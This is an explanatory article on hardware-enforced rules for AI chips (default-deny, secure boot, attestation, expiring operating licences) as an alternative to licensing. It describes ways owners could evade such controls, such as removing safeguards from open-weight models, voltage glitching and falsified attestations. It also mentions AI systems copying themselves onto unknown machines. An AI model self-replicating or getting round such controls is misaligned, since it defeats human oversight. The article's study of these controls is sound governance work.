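# Hardware-based enforcement of software rules as an alternative to central licensing

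## Why put the check in the processor

Hardware-based enforcement of software rules means building a processor that runs a program only after the program has passed a check. The device carries out the check itself when somebody tries to start the program, and nobody has to give permission. The more familiar way to control a dangerous technology is central licensing, in which an authority decides case by case who may develop or run the software, or use the chip, and can withdraw permission later. Governments license medicines and aircraft in roughly this way, and many proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) follow the same model.

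Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, is a prominent advocate of the hardware route, but the idea predates his version of it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might abuse AI, describes a workshop where participants discussed chips with built-in access restrictions, and chips with hard-coded software properties that would break down if somebody tampered with them. According to the report, such chips were worth considering because AI was moving onto specialised hardware, and it is easier to design and spread a secure version of one specialised chip than of every general-purpose computer.

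### Software spreads easily, chips do not

A licensing authority has power over companies that want to stay in business, but much less over a person who downloads a file and runs it at home. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, raised this problem at the end of his written testimony. He said that research on building safe AI does nothing about people who deliberately deploy an unsafe system, and that stopping software from spreading looks essentially impossible.

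The main worry is open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that store what it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can easily copy the file, and the developer cannot recall it. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, written for a Senate forum that December, called it trivially easy to remove such safeguards from open models. He asked that every copy of an open-source system register itself and contain code that would let a regulator shut it down. But somebody who can remove a model's safeguards can probably remove its shutdown code too, whereas a person who can only edit the file cannot remove a check inside the chip.

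Russell gave a sharper warning in ERR's *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster. He said that within a year, open-weight models could become so capable that publishing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. In ERR's summary, his only remedy is a lock that manufacturers build into the chip and nobody can remove. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), an English digest of the interview from November 2026, calls the lock a possible safeguard, which is closer to the tentative wording of his Senate testimony. The danger is still largely a forecast. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the British defence institute, notes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models, which people use through the developer's own service.

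Someone can favour enforcing rules in the chip without wanting fewer open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats limits on distributing models as counterproductive and software safeguards as insufficient. It favours hardware partly because a rule in the chip does not depend on restricting access.

Unlike files, AI accelerators are scarce. These are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors in data centres. Russell testified that very few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. In an interview in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian says that a single Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the chips, and a single German company makes the high-precision optics inside those machines. He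 says a handful of governments could control the supply of new chips. China has come closest to a complete supply chain of its own but still needs components from abroad.

How much this helps depends on what the rule is meant to stop, and some arithmetic shows why. The usual measure of computation in AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for every word fragment in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion word fragments of text therefore needs

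6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 200 years for this, so developers use thousands at once. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and a project of that size is hard to hide.

Running the finished model takes far less computation than training it. Each word fragment the model produces takes roughly two FLOP per weight, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ in the example, and one or a few accelerators can do that many times a second. The scarcity of chips therefore makes a strong case for hardware rules about training, but a weaker one for rules about running a model that is already public. To stop someone who has downloaded the model, the check has to be in nearly every chip that could run it.

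### From blacklist to default-deny

Most personal computers today run any program they receive, unless a virus scanner or similar filter flags it as harmful. Russell calls these type-A machines. He wants to replace them with type-B machines, which run only programs that somebody has shown to be safe. Security engineers call the type-B rule default-deny.

Computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot decide, gives a reason to prefer hardware enforcement. Let *D* be the set of programs that break some rule about behaviour, and let *V* be a guardrail, a mechanism that decides whether each program may reach the computer. *V* is sound if it blocks every program in *D*, and complete if it blocks no others. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) derives two limits for any such set that contains some programs but not all.

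A finite blacklist is never sound, because *D* has infinitely many members. Anyone can keep adding instructions that do nothing to a harmful program, and each addition makes a new harmful program, so a finite list will always miss some. No filtering algorithm, however sophisticated, is both sound and complete, since it would be a general method for deciding which programs belong to *D*, and no such method exists. These results assume idealised computers with unlimited memory. Real machines are finite, but they have too many possible states for anyone to check them all, so the limits still apply in practice.

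Default-deny gets around both limits by giving up completeness. It can block every program that breaks the rule, but it also blocks harmless programs for which nobody has supplied evidence. The developer has to find the evidence, so the machine only has to verify it. The theorems don't establish how many useful programs would be blocked, and the appeal of default-deny depends heavily on that number.

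An AI model's weights are data that an ordinary program can load to run the model. A default-deny chip that checked only programs would approve the loading program once and then run any model. In his testimony, Russell refers to checking "each software object", which is broad enough to cover both programs and weights. Any rule aimed at AI would have to cover both.

### Russell's proposal

A slide headed "Certifying digital ecosystem" in Russell's May 2023 talk *Safe AI* gives the shortest statement of the scheme: software carries certificates or proofs of safety, hardware requires certified software, and software requires certifying hardware.

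The first two lines are default-deny. The third is the reverse restriction, under which a program will not work on a machine that lacks the check. It is meant to get people to switch, since few would otherwise buy a computer that runs less software than their old one. If software vendors release their new versions only for type-B machines, owners of type-A machines gradually lose access to software they want. Russell grants that the change would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users, and offers this as a way to speed it up. The incentive should work on an office that needs current software, but it does little to sway someone who keeps an old machine only to run one downloaded model, whose publisher had no reason to require a checking chip.

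In his Senate testimony, Russell described the check in two stages. At first the hardware would only confirm that an authorised software producer had signed the program, much as many web browsers already do. Later the program would come with a proof of safety that the hardware could verify efficiently, a technique from the 1990s called proof-carrying code. Russell called this the most robust and general solution and said that it needs no "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". He repeated the point in *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk to AI safety researchers, where he said that checking proofs in hardware "doesn't require any certificate authority" and can happen autonomously.

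### What a signature shows

Whether that claim is right depends on what the authority does in the signature stage, and so on what a signature is.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that anyone can compute with a fixed public formula. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and for formulas still considered secure, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Two programs with the same hash can therefore be treated as identical.

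A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner can give to everyone. The two are mathematically linked, but working out the private key from the public one would take today's computers impossibly long.

A digital signature combines these tools. The producer hashes the program, applies the private key to the hash, and ships the result with the program. A device that has the public key recomputes the hash and checks the signature against it. If the check passes, the holder of the private key signed this file and nobody has altered it since. The signature shows that a particular key holder approved the program, not that the program is safe.

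The device must also verify that its own checking routine is genuine. Firmware, the low-level software that the manufacturer stores in the device and can usually update, controls much of the startup process. An attacker who replaced the firmware could leave out the check. An earlier check can verify the firmware, but that check needs protection too, so the chain of checks must begin with a small part of the chip that the manufacturer fixes at production. This part is called the root of trust, and it typically contains a little unchangeable code and a public key or its hash. Whoever holds the matching private key ultimately controls what the device accepts.

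A certificate authority is an organisation that signs statements about which public key belongs to whom. In Russell's signature stage, a body of this kind has to decide which producers are authorised, and programs from other producers cannot run. That body is in effect a licensing authority. Proofs remove the need for it because the chip verifies the steps of the argument, and a proof from an anonymous programmer counts as much as one from a large company, so Russell's claim holds on this narrow point.

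### Four tasks, and who does them

But the claim covers only part of the work. Any scheme for controlling software requires four tasks: writing the rule, judging whether a program meets it, blocking the program if it does not, and changing the rule when circumstances change.

In Apple's App Store, enforcement is local and everything else is central. Apple writes and revises the guidelines for apps, its reviewers judge each app that a developer submits, and Apple signs the ones that pass. Each customer's phone then blocks any app without a valid signature, even when the phone has no connection to Apple. This local blocking makes no difference to a developer whom Apple has turned down.

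An AI chip could work the same way. In the Nautilus interview, the philosopher Wesley Holliday describes a working paper from October 2026 on chips that can run existing models but not practically train new ones. He says the chips could be set to run only approved models that had passed some safety standards. Someone would still have to approve the models.

With proofs, the licensing body that plays Apple's role would no longer have to judge whether software follows the rule, but writing the rule would be as hard as before. Russell said in his testimony that nobody yet knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. A year later he called "safe" too general to define, since it varies with context and culture, and proposed red lines instead: an AI system must not copy itself without permission, break into other computers, or advise terrorists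 on biological weapons. He wanted these lines to be politically defensible and clear enough for automatic detection. A chip can enforce such a list, but people still have to make the political decision about what goes on it.

Changing the rule raises a similar difficulty. Russell argues that the US needs a new regulatory agency because AI moves too fast for Congress to keep up by passing bills, and he points out that the European Union had to add a section on large language models to its AI Act while still drafting it. A rule fixed permanently in a chip would age at least as badly as a law. If the rule can be updated, whoever controls the updates holds much of the power that the proposal seemed to remove.

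Russell still sees a role for authorities. In the same testimony, he calls the licensing of providers a prerequisite for effective regulation, along with the registration of hardware, software and possibly large training runs. In an NDTV interview, *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, given after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower AI development in September 2026, he asked for a barrier that developers may cross only once they have demonstrated the necessary safety properties, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. He seems to want regulators to oversee the companies they can reach and the chip to enforce the rules on everyone else. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes a similar division, in which society agrees on the standards and hardware enforces them automatically.

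Local blocking is also attractive between rival states because, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) observes, there may be no single inspector whom they would all trust with a close view of their AI programmes. The proposed designs differ mainly in what the device checks. It may check a signature on the program, a formal proof that comes with the code, or a ruleset that a separate guarantee processor enforces on the accelerator. It may instead check for an operating licence and stop or slow the chip without one, which is the purpose of the off-switch that Petrie describes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025).

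## Running only signed code: secure boot and trusted computing

The most common of these checks is a signature on the program. Most phones and PCs carry it out every time they start, in a sequence called secure boot, where each piece of software runs only if its digital signature is valid. Apple's phones are a clear example because one company controls every step. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the sequence:

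1. When the owner turns the phone on, the processor runs the Boot ROM, the unchangeable code that serves as the phone's root of trust and contains Apple's public key.
2. The Boot ROM uses that key to check the signature on iBoot, the bootloader, whose job is to load the operating system. If the signature is valid, iBoot runs.
3. iBoot checks the signature on the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it.

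If a check fails, the phone enters a repair mode instead of starting normally, and the owner has to connect it to a computer by USB and restore it to factory settings.

An attacker who alters the kernel fails at iBoot's check, and one who replaces iBoot to skip that check fails at the Boot ROM's.

Secure boot checks only the software that starts the machine. An iPhone also checks each app, but a Windows PC will run nearly any program once Windows has started, so in Russell's terms a PC with secure boot is still a type-A machine. Enforcing a rule about AI would need a longer chain of checks, covering the boot code, the operating system, the program that loads the model, and the model's weights.

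### Recording instead of blocking

Measured boot follows a similar sequence but does not block anything. Each component hashes the next one before it runs and passes the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most recent PCs. *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, from a book on an early version of the technology, notes that a machine may end up in any state, but the TPM will have a record of it.

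The TPM keeps this record in a few registers, and software cannot write to them directly. It can only submit a new measurement, which the TPM combines with what is already there. *Windows Measured Boot* gives the rule:

new register value = hash (old register value joined with new measurement)

A toy example shows the effect. Real hashes are up to 78 digits long, so here the "hash" of a number is the remainder when its square is divided by 97. "Joined" means written side by side. The register starts at 0, and the machine measures its bootloader, then its kernel. In the right-hand column, somebody has altered the bootloader but not the kernel.

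| | Original bootloader | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the bootloader | 12 | 13 |
| Register after the first step | 12² leaves 47 | 13² leaves 72 |
| Measurement of the kernel | 35 | 35 |
| Register after the second step | 4735² leaves 33 | 7235² leaves 48 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because the second step builds on the first. The altered bootloader cannot erase its own measurement, which the TPM stored before the bootloader ran. It could still report a false measurement of the kernel. In the toy version, reporting 57 instead of 35 would bring the register back to 33. With a real hash, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number.

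The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps a log of every measurement. GRUB, a bootloader common on Linux computers, logs each command it runs and each file it loads, according to the GNU Project. The log isn't protected from editing, but anyone can check it by applying the rule to its entries and comparing the result with the value in the register.

According to *Measured Boot and Event Log across TF-A / OP-TEE / U-Boot / Linux* (2024), a machine that already checks signatures might also keep a record of what it runs, because the owner or a remote server may want to confirm everything that ran. A valid signature does not show which of several approved versions the machine started, and an older one may have a known flaw.

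Records can also restrict what a machine does. In *Trusted Computing*, an analysis for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Schoen (2003) describes sealed storage, which makes a decryption key available only to the same software on the same machine. Altered software can still run, but it can't open files encrypted with that key.

### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about which software it is running. Typically, a remote party called the verifier sends the device a fresh random number. The TPM signs this number together with its register values, using a private key that stays inside the chip. The verifier checks the signature and a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. As long as nobody has extracted the private key, the verifier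 knows which software the machine started.

The verifier still has to decide whether the attested software is acceptable. Schoen points out that the hash in an attestation only distinguishes one program from another and doesn't show whether either is good. Somebody has to judge which programs are acceptable and keep a list of their hashes.

AI accelerators already have some of this technology. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from an American security think tank, says that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the features that usage restrictions would need. Some companies use these features to make sure that only approved software has loaded, or to check remotely that nobody has compromised a chip. Google runs these remote checks in its own data centres.

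The main commercial use is confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a customer's data from the company that owns the machine. The customer first requests an attestation and sends the data only if it shows that the right software is running. A commenter on *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, an undated forum post, describes using such a service to talk to an open-weight model on Nvidia chips without the host being able to read the conversation. The commenter also relays an expert's view that Nvidia's version has probably had little testing so far. That is forum opinion, but CNAS also says that commercial mechanisms of this sort usually aren't built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

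In confidential computing, the machine's operator wants the customer's business, and the customer withholds its data if the attestation is wrong. A regulator trying to stop someone from running a dangerous open-weight model would often have nothing comparable to withhold, since that person already has the model, the chip and the electricity. The regulator can use attestation to detect a violation if the machine is online and its owner answers, but stopping the violation requires a local block or some other penalty.

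### Who holds the keys

The same cryptography can support two ways of setting up a TPM, which Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) calls lockdown and certainty. Under lockdown, the chip comes with a list of trusted keys, and the machine will start only software signed with one of them. Under certainty, the owner chooses the trusted keys, and the chip reports to the owner whether the software matches.

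Apple's phones are an example of lockdown. The Boot ROM holds Apple's public key, and an owner who wants to run a different operating system cannot add another key.

Control is more divided on PCs. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys in the machine's firmware. The platform key at the top usually belongs to the manufacturer. Below it are the key enrolment keys, held by Microsoft and sometimes by the manufacturer too. Anyone who holds one of these can change the list of certificates and programs that the machine accepts before the operating system starts, and the list of those it rejects even if they were once approved. Owners can generally turn secure boot off, though Microsoft advises against it.

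In practice, Microsoft has much influence over this arrangement. Every Windows device since 2012, when Windows 8 introduced secure boot, has carried the same set of Microsoft certificates, including one for signing other companies' bootloaders. To start on an ordinary PC without the owner changing any settings, a new operating system needs a signature that leads back to Microsoft.

The original certificates date from 2011, and their expiry shows that a local check needs continued maintenance. The certificate for changing the two lists expired on 24 June 2026, and the one for other companies' bootloaders expired on 27 June. The one for the Windows bootloader expires on 19 October. Notebookcheck's *Windows Secure Boot security deadline arrives today* (2026) put the number of affected motherboards in the billions.

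Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), published four months before the first deadline, said that a PC without the replacement certificates would still start, run normally and install ordinary Windows updates after the old ones expired. It would no longer receive new protection for the start-up sequence, including additions to the list of rejected software. Microsoft planned to update most machines automatically, but some also needed new firmware from a manufacturer that might no longer support them. Windows 10 machines outside the extended update programme would not get the new certificates, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026*.

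A PC that isn't updated keeps working but gradually becomes less safe. If researchers find a flaw in a signed bootloader after the certificates expire, up-to-date machines will reject that bootloader, while outdated ones will continue to accept it. Microsoft had good reason to choose this, since the alternative was to disable computers whose owners had done nothing wrong. But if a rule about dangerous AI worked this way, an owner could avoid new restrictions by never updating the chip. With an expiring operating licence, the chip instead stops or slows down if nobody renews the licence.

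Control of the keys can also change, as it did with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX lets a program run inside an enclave, a protected region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Before an enclave starts, the processor checks its signature. This feature, called launch control, at first accepted only code that Intel had approved. In *SGX notes from KS/LPC*, a message to other Linux developers, Lutomirski (2017) complained that he would apparently have to sign a non-disclosure agreement even to learn how to get approval. He rejected the claim that launch control was a root of trust and called it "just licensing", since the protections would work equally well without it, although he allowed that it might make enclaves harder for malware to use.

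Linux developers would not support SGX unless the kernel could decide which enclaves run. Sakkinen (2019), in *SGX Upstreaming Story*, dates the first attempt to add SGX to Linux to April 2016, when enclaves could run only with Intel's approval. The first plans for flexible launch control followed that year. Christopherson (2020), in *x86/{cpufeatures,msr}: Add Intel SGX Launch Control hardware bits*, explains that the processor keeps the hash of one public key in four registers, and an enclave starts only if the holder of the matching private key has signed it. In rigid mode, the registers are fixed or missing, and an outside party such as Intel decides what runs. In flexible mode, the operating system can write a new hash into them and so choose whose signature is accepted. Linux refuses to create enclaves in rigid mode because the kernel would lose control of that decision.

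According to the Linux kernel documentation, the computer's firmware settings determine whether the registers are writable, so in practice whoever administers the machine usually makes the choice. The processor still does the blocking, but the administrator can now judge the software instead of Intel. Intel presumably gave way because it needed Linux, which runs on most servers. A single customer would have had much less leverage. The stakes were also lower than with Apple, since a program that Intel had not approved could still run outside an enclave.

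### The dispute over trusted computing

Around 2000, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and other companies began to promote TPMs and attestation for ordinary PCs under the name "trusted computing". The effort drew strong opposition, and most of the objections apply equally to chips that enforce rules about AI.

In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, worried mainly that whoever controlled the infrastructure would have power over everyone else, as if everybody had to use the same bank or lawyer. In one of his examples, a law firm that has received protected documents from a thousand clients may need a signed certificate from each of them before it can move the files to a different word processor. The firm will probably keep its current software, so the software company can raise its prices. Anderson also expected censorship to grow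 step by step. A court would first order machines to delete something almost everyone condemns, then a litigant would obtain an order against a disputed document, and eventually governments would use the same mechanism against their critics.

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, objected that trusted computing would let somebody other than the owner control the computer. In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he proposed calling it "treacherous computing" for that reason. He pointed out that programs could keep downloading new rules, so a buyer who had studied and accepted the original restrictions might face different ones after coming to depend on the program.

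Schoen was more sympathetic to the technology. He thought protected memory and key storage would help PC owners, and he corrected critics who believed the new machines would refuse to run unapproved software. His complaint was about attestation. In 2003, some banks' websites claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers got around this by having another browser identify itself as Microsoft's. An attestation would have made that impossible. The industry replied that nobody had to provide one, but Schoen thought this was unrealistic because a person who needs the bank will agree to its demands.

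He also rejected default-deny for personal computers. If a machine keeps programs from interfering with one another, he argued, there is no security reason to prohibit any of them, and nobody has to take on the daunting task of deciding which software is bad. This argument works well when the danger is that one program will steal another's data, but it is much less convincing for AI, where a program might cause harm by sending messages to the outside world without touching anything else on the computer.

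On PCs, the worst of these predictions have not come true. Anderson suggested that by 2008 the drawbacks of turning trusted computing off might be intolerable, but people still run whatever they like on their PCs. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman called the TPMs of the time harmless because they had failed to enforce copy restrictions. By 2022 he had changed his mind. Newer TPMs supported attestation properly, and on Android phones Google's version of it was preventing some banking apps from running on GrapheneOS, a modified Android. Schoen had described almost this situation nineteen years earlier. His warning about social pressure has held up better than the fears of mass deletion, which suggests that attestation becomes hard to refuse once important services request it.

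### Owner override, and rules that bind the owner

Schoen proposed a remedy called owner override. In the technical version, described in his *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, an owner who is physically present could make the TPM sign an attestation as if its registers held values of the owner's choice. A virus could not do this because it cannot press a button on the machine. Attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge, but nobody could use it to punish changes the owner had made deliberately. According to Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, the idea would prevent most of the loss of control and keep most of the security benefits, but the companies resisted it.

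Schoen acknowledged that with an override, players could still cheat in online games, and a research project that borrows computing time from volunteers could not be sure that they had run the right program. More generally, nobody could trust a computer without also trusting its owner.

Yet many AI safety rules have to bind the person who owns the chip. Suppose that a treaty allows a data centre to run only approved models, and that inspectors ask each accelerator for an attestation. With owner override, the operator could load a forbidden model and have the chips report an approved one. Honest operators would suffer too, because inspectors could not tell their attestations from false ones. Anderson credits Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe, with one argument for constraining users, which is that we want to stop people from tampering with a car's odometer before they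 sell it. An odometer with an owner override would be useless to the buyer, just as attestations that the operator could falsify would be useless to inspectors.

The conflict is narrower when the owner and the user are different people. Schoen noted that a company could still use attestation to control what its employees run, since the company owns the computers. A cloud provider could do the same with customers who rent its accelerators. Override therefore still allows rules that bind these customers, if the provider is willing to enforce them, but it defeats rules meant to bind the provider itself or a government that owns its chips.

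The main alternative to owner override is legal regulation against the misuse of attestation. Stanford CIS (2003), in a reply to Schoen, compared the two. The chip would always report accurately, but the law would limit who could demand a report and for what purpose. The reply does not settle which approach is better, but it observes that companies can easily present an anti-competitive motive as a security concern. For AI, only the legal approach preserves a rule that binds owners. It would allow inspectors to ask whether a data centre was running a prohibited model, but forbid a software company to ask whether a customer was using a rival's product. Somebody, probably a court or a regulator, would have to decide which demands were legitimate.

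### Allow-lists of AI models

The forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* applies the idea of signed code to AI. It proposes that a GPU should refuse to load a model's weights unless the model has a certificate showing that it meets some safety standard. The post compares these certificates to the ones websites use for encrypted connections.

Certifying that a model is safe is harder than certifying a website. A website certificate usually shows only that its holder controls a particular web address, which an automated system can verify in seconds, and many fraudulent sites have one. Nobody has a similar test for whether a model is safe, as the author acknowledges. The author therefore proposes checking the model's integrity instead. If AI companies release their models with reasonable safeguards, the GPU could accept only the original files and reject versions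 altered to remove those safeguards.

A chip that runs only approved models would also reject many harmless ones. People fine-tune a model, training it a little further on new examples, to teach it medical vocabulary or a minority language. Changing even one weight changes the file's hash, and the new hash does not show how large the change was or what it did. The chip therefore cannot distinguish a model fine-tuned to handle Estonian from one fine-tuned to ignore its safeguards. Even converting the weights to lower precision so that they fit on a smaller computer creates a new file that needs its own approval.

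The post suggests applying the check only to models at or above Anthropic's ASL-3, a capability level at which the company requires stronger protections. This would exempt hobbyists who work with weak models, but the chip needs a way to identify those models, and it cannot do so from the hash of an unfamiliar file. It could use a crude measure such as the number of weights, although small models keep improving. Otherwise, weak models would also need certificates to show that they are exempt.

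A central body could also test and certify each variant, but this would be slow and expensive if thousands of people wanted approval. It could instead authorise trusted developers to sign their own variants, which comes close to licensing developers. Alternatively, the chip could sign a record of the approved model and training examples used in fine-tuning. An evaluator could then check the examples for dangerous material, but the record would not show how the finished model behaves.

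An AI model is also hard to recognise on a GPU, which receives blocks of numbers and instructions for multiplying them. A weather simulation can look much the same. If the check applied only to files labelled as AI models, people could remove the label. To prevent this, the chip would have to accept only approved programs, and each approved program would have to check any weights it loaded. Scientists who write their own GPU programs would then need either approval for every new version or an environment too restricted to run a large model. This burden is the main drawback of default-deny on an accelerator, and the proposal doesn't estimate it.

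The author would put the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, because new chips need recent versions of it. But CUDA runs on the owner's computer, so the owner could try to modify it. The check would be much stronger if code inside the GPU verified the software that controls it, as Apple's Boot ROM verifies iBoot. A commenter recommends building the check into the chip for this reason. The author thinks the economic obstacles are larger than the technical ones, since Nvidia has little reason to limit what its customers can run.

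### Valid signatures on unsafe code

PCs that use secure boot need a list of rejected software because some bootloaders with valid signatures have turned out to contain serious flaws. When Microsoft adds a bootloader to the list, the signature still shows that the holder of the key approved that exact file, but people now know more about the file than they did when it was approved.

An AI model is more likely than a bootloader to have flaws that are discovered after approval. A bootloader has a narrow job and source code that reviewers can read, whereas a large model responds to whatever its users type, and evaluators can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Discovering a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards does not change the file, so the chip would keep accepting it until the approving body withdrew its certificate and the device received notice of the withdrawal.

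## Chips that stop without a licence

A notice of withdrawal has no effect until it reaches the chip, so an owner who wants to keep using a banned model can disconnect the machine. An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that the chip needs to keep working, so a disconnected chip eventually stops or slows down. The chip still does the blocking, but an authority has to approve every renewal, so this scheme centralises power more than any other hardware scheme.

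### Licensing a developer and licensing a chip

A developer licence is a legal permission to train or release a model. A regulator can fine a company that works without one, but the company's computers will still run. A chip licence is a small signed file that the chip checks, and the chip stops without a valid one. This restricts even people whom no court can reach. But the chip cannot detect what its owner is doing or why, so the issuer has to find that out some other way.

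As of late 2026, no government appears to require a licence to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require approval before training. The European Union comes closer to central control. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model from the market or recall it, though a recall achieves little once the weights are public.

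Governments license the sale of chips. The Trump administration has allowed Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200 accelerator case by case, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Officials decide before the chip leaves the country and have little control over it afterwards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

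An operating licence would let officials repeat the decision for as long as the chip is in use. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes tying the operating licence to the terms of the export licence, starting with chips going to places where diversion is likely. Some companies already require this kind of licence for hardware they sell, for commercial reasons.

### From request to shutdown

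The designs differ in detail, but a typical licence goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip an identity, such as a serial number or a private key, and the issuer records who owns it.
2. The chip generates a nonce, a number that it will use only once. The owner sends the nonce to the issuer and asks for a licence.
3. The issuer decides whether to approve the request. If it does, it signs a message containing the nonce and the amount of use it permits.
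4. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, confirms that the nonce is the one it generated, and adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
5. The chip reduces the allowance as it works. When nothing is left, it stops until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. In Petrie's 2025 design, it is a random 128-bit number. Suppose a million chips each contain 10,000 circuits, and every circuit needs its own licence twice a day. Over five years the issuer would sign about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any of the old ones is about 1 in 10²⁵.

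The permitted amount can be a period of time, which requires a clock that the owner cannot set back, or a quantity of computation, which requires only a counter. Petrie uses a counter that starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on and falls by one with each authorised operation. Owners therefore can't keep a reserve through a restart. However, every restart, including one after a power cut, requires a new licence.

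Counting computation also helps the issuer identify who is planning a large computation. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, an accelerator performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. Training the model with 70 billion weights from the earlier example would take roughly 2,400 of these monthly allowances. An issuer could approve small requests automatically and question requests for thousands of allowances. A developer might split the request among front companies, so the issuer would also need reliable records of who owns the chips.

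### Why the permission has to expire

If an off-switch relied on sending a chip a command to stop, the chip's owner could block the command, because the owner controls the cables and the building. Petrie points out that there is no reliable way to send an off signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown locations.

With a renewable licence, the owner instead needs a message from the issuer to keep the chip running, and cannot forge one without the issuer's private key. If the owner cuts the connection, the chip cannot receive a renewal and stops when its licence expires. Engineers call this arrangement a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

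To revoke a licence, the issuer declines to renew it, and the chip stops when its remaining allowance runs out. The length of the licence therefore determines how much computation an owner can still do after losing permission. With 30 days left, an owner running 10,000 of the accelerators described above at full speed can perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train the example model four times. With one day left, they can complete about a seventh of the training. Short licences make revocation quick, but they also mean that a brief failure at the issuer stops everybody's chips.

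Petrie suggests that later versions might also permit computation only for specific model weights or approved workloads. Once the issuer stopped renewing a model's licence, every chip with the check would stop running that model, including chips that nobody had located. These chips would not run an altered copy either, because they would run only the weights named in a current licence. This could be valuable if an AI system had copied itself onto machines its developers did not know about, although it would not stop copies on chips without the check.

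### Where to put the check

Several designs share this idea. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed giving chips a supply of cryptographic tokens, so that they would need permission to run much as they need electricity. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described offline licensing in 2024 as a way to make some chips safe enough to export. They also considered letting a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. That restriction needs no renewals and makes it hard to assemble enough chips for a large training run, but it doesn't limit what a small group of chips can do.

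The quickest way to introduce licences is through firmware, and Petrie proposed a version of this before turning to new hardware. The manufacturer would add the licence check in an update, which could take less than a year, but the chip must already have three features:

- It must verify the firmware's signature, or the owner could install firmware without the check.
- It must refuse to go back to older firmware, or the owner could reinstall the version from before the update.
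- It must have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, so that it can remember which licences it has used.

Nvidia's public documentation suggests that its H100 accelerator has all three. The weakness is that the chip checks the licence in only one place. Someone with physical access and good equipment might disrupt that check, for instance with a precisely timed change in voltage, and the rest of the chip would then work normally.

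CNAS would move the check into a dedicated security module, a protected part of the chip that blocks the chip unless both the licence and the firmware are up to date. PCs that miss their security updates keep running, but an owner who refused an update to this chip would lose the use of it. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. In the meantime, it recommends chips that show permanent signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

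Petrie's 2025 design spreads the licence check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each generate a nonce, verify a licence and keep a separate allowance. Each block also performs a simple task that the chip needs, such as directing data to the left or right. If a block has no allowance, it stops doing this task and the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

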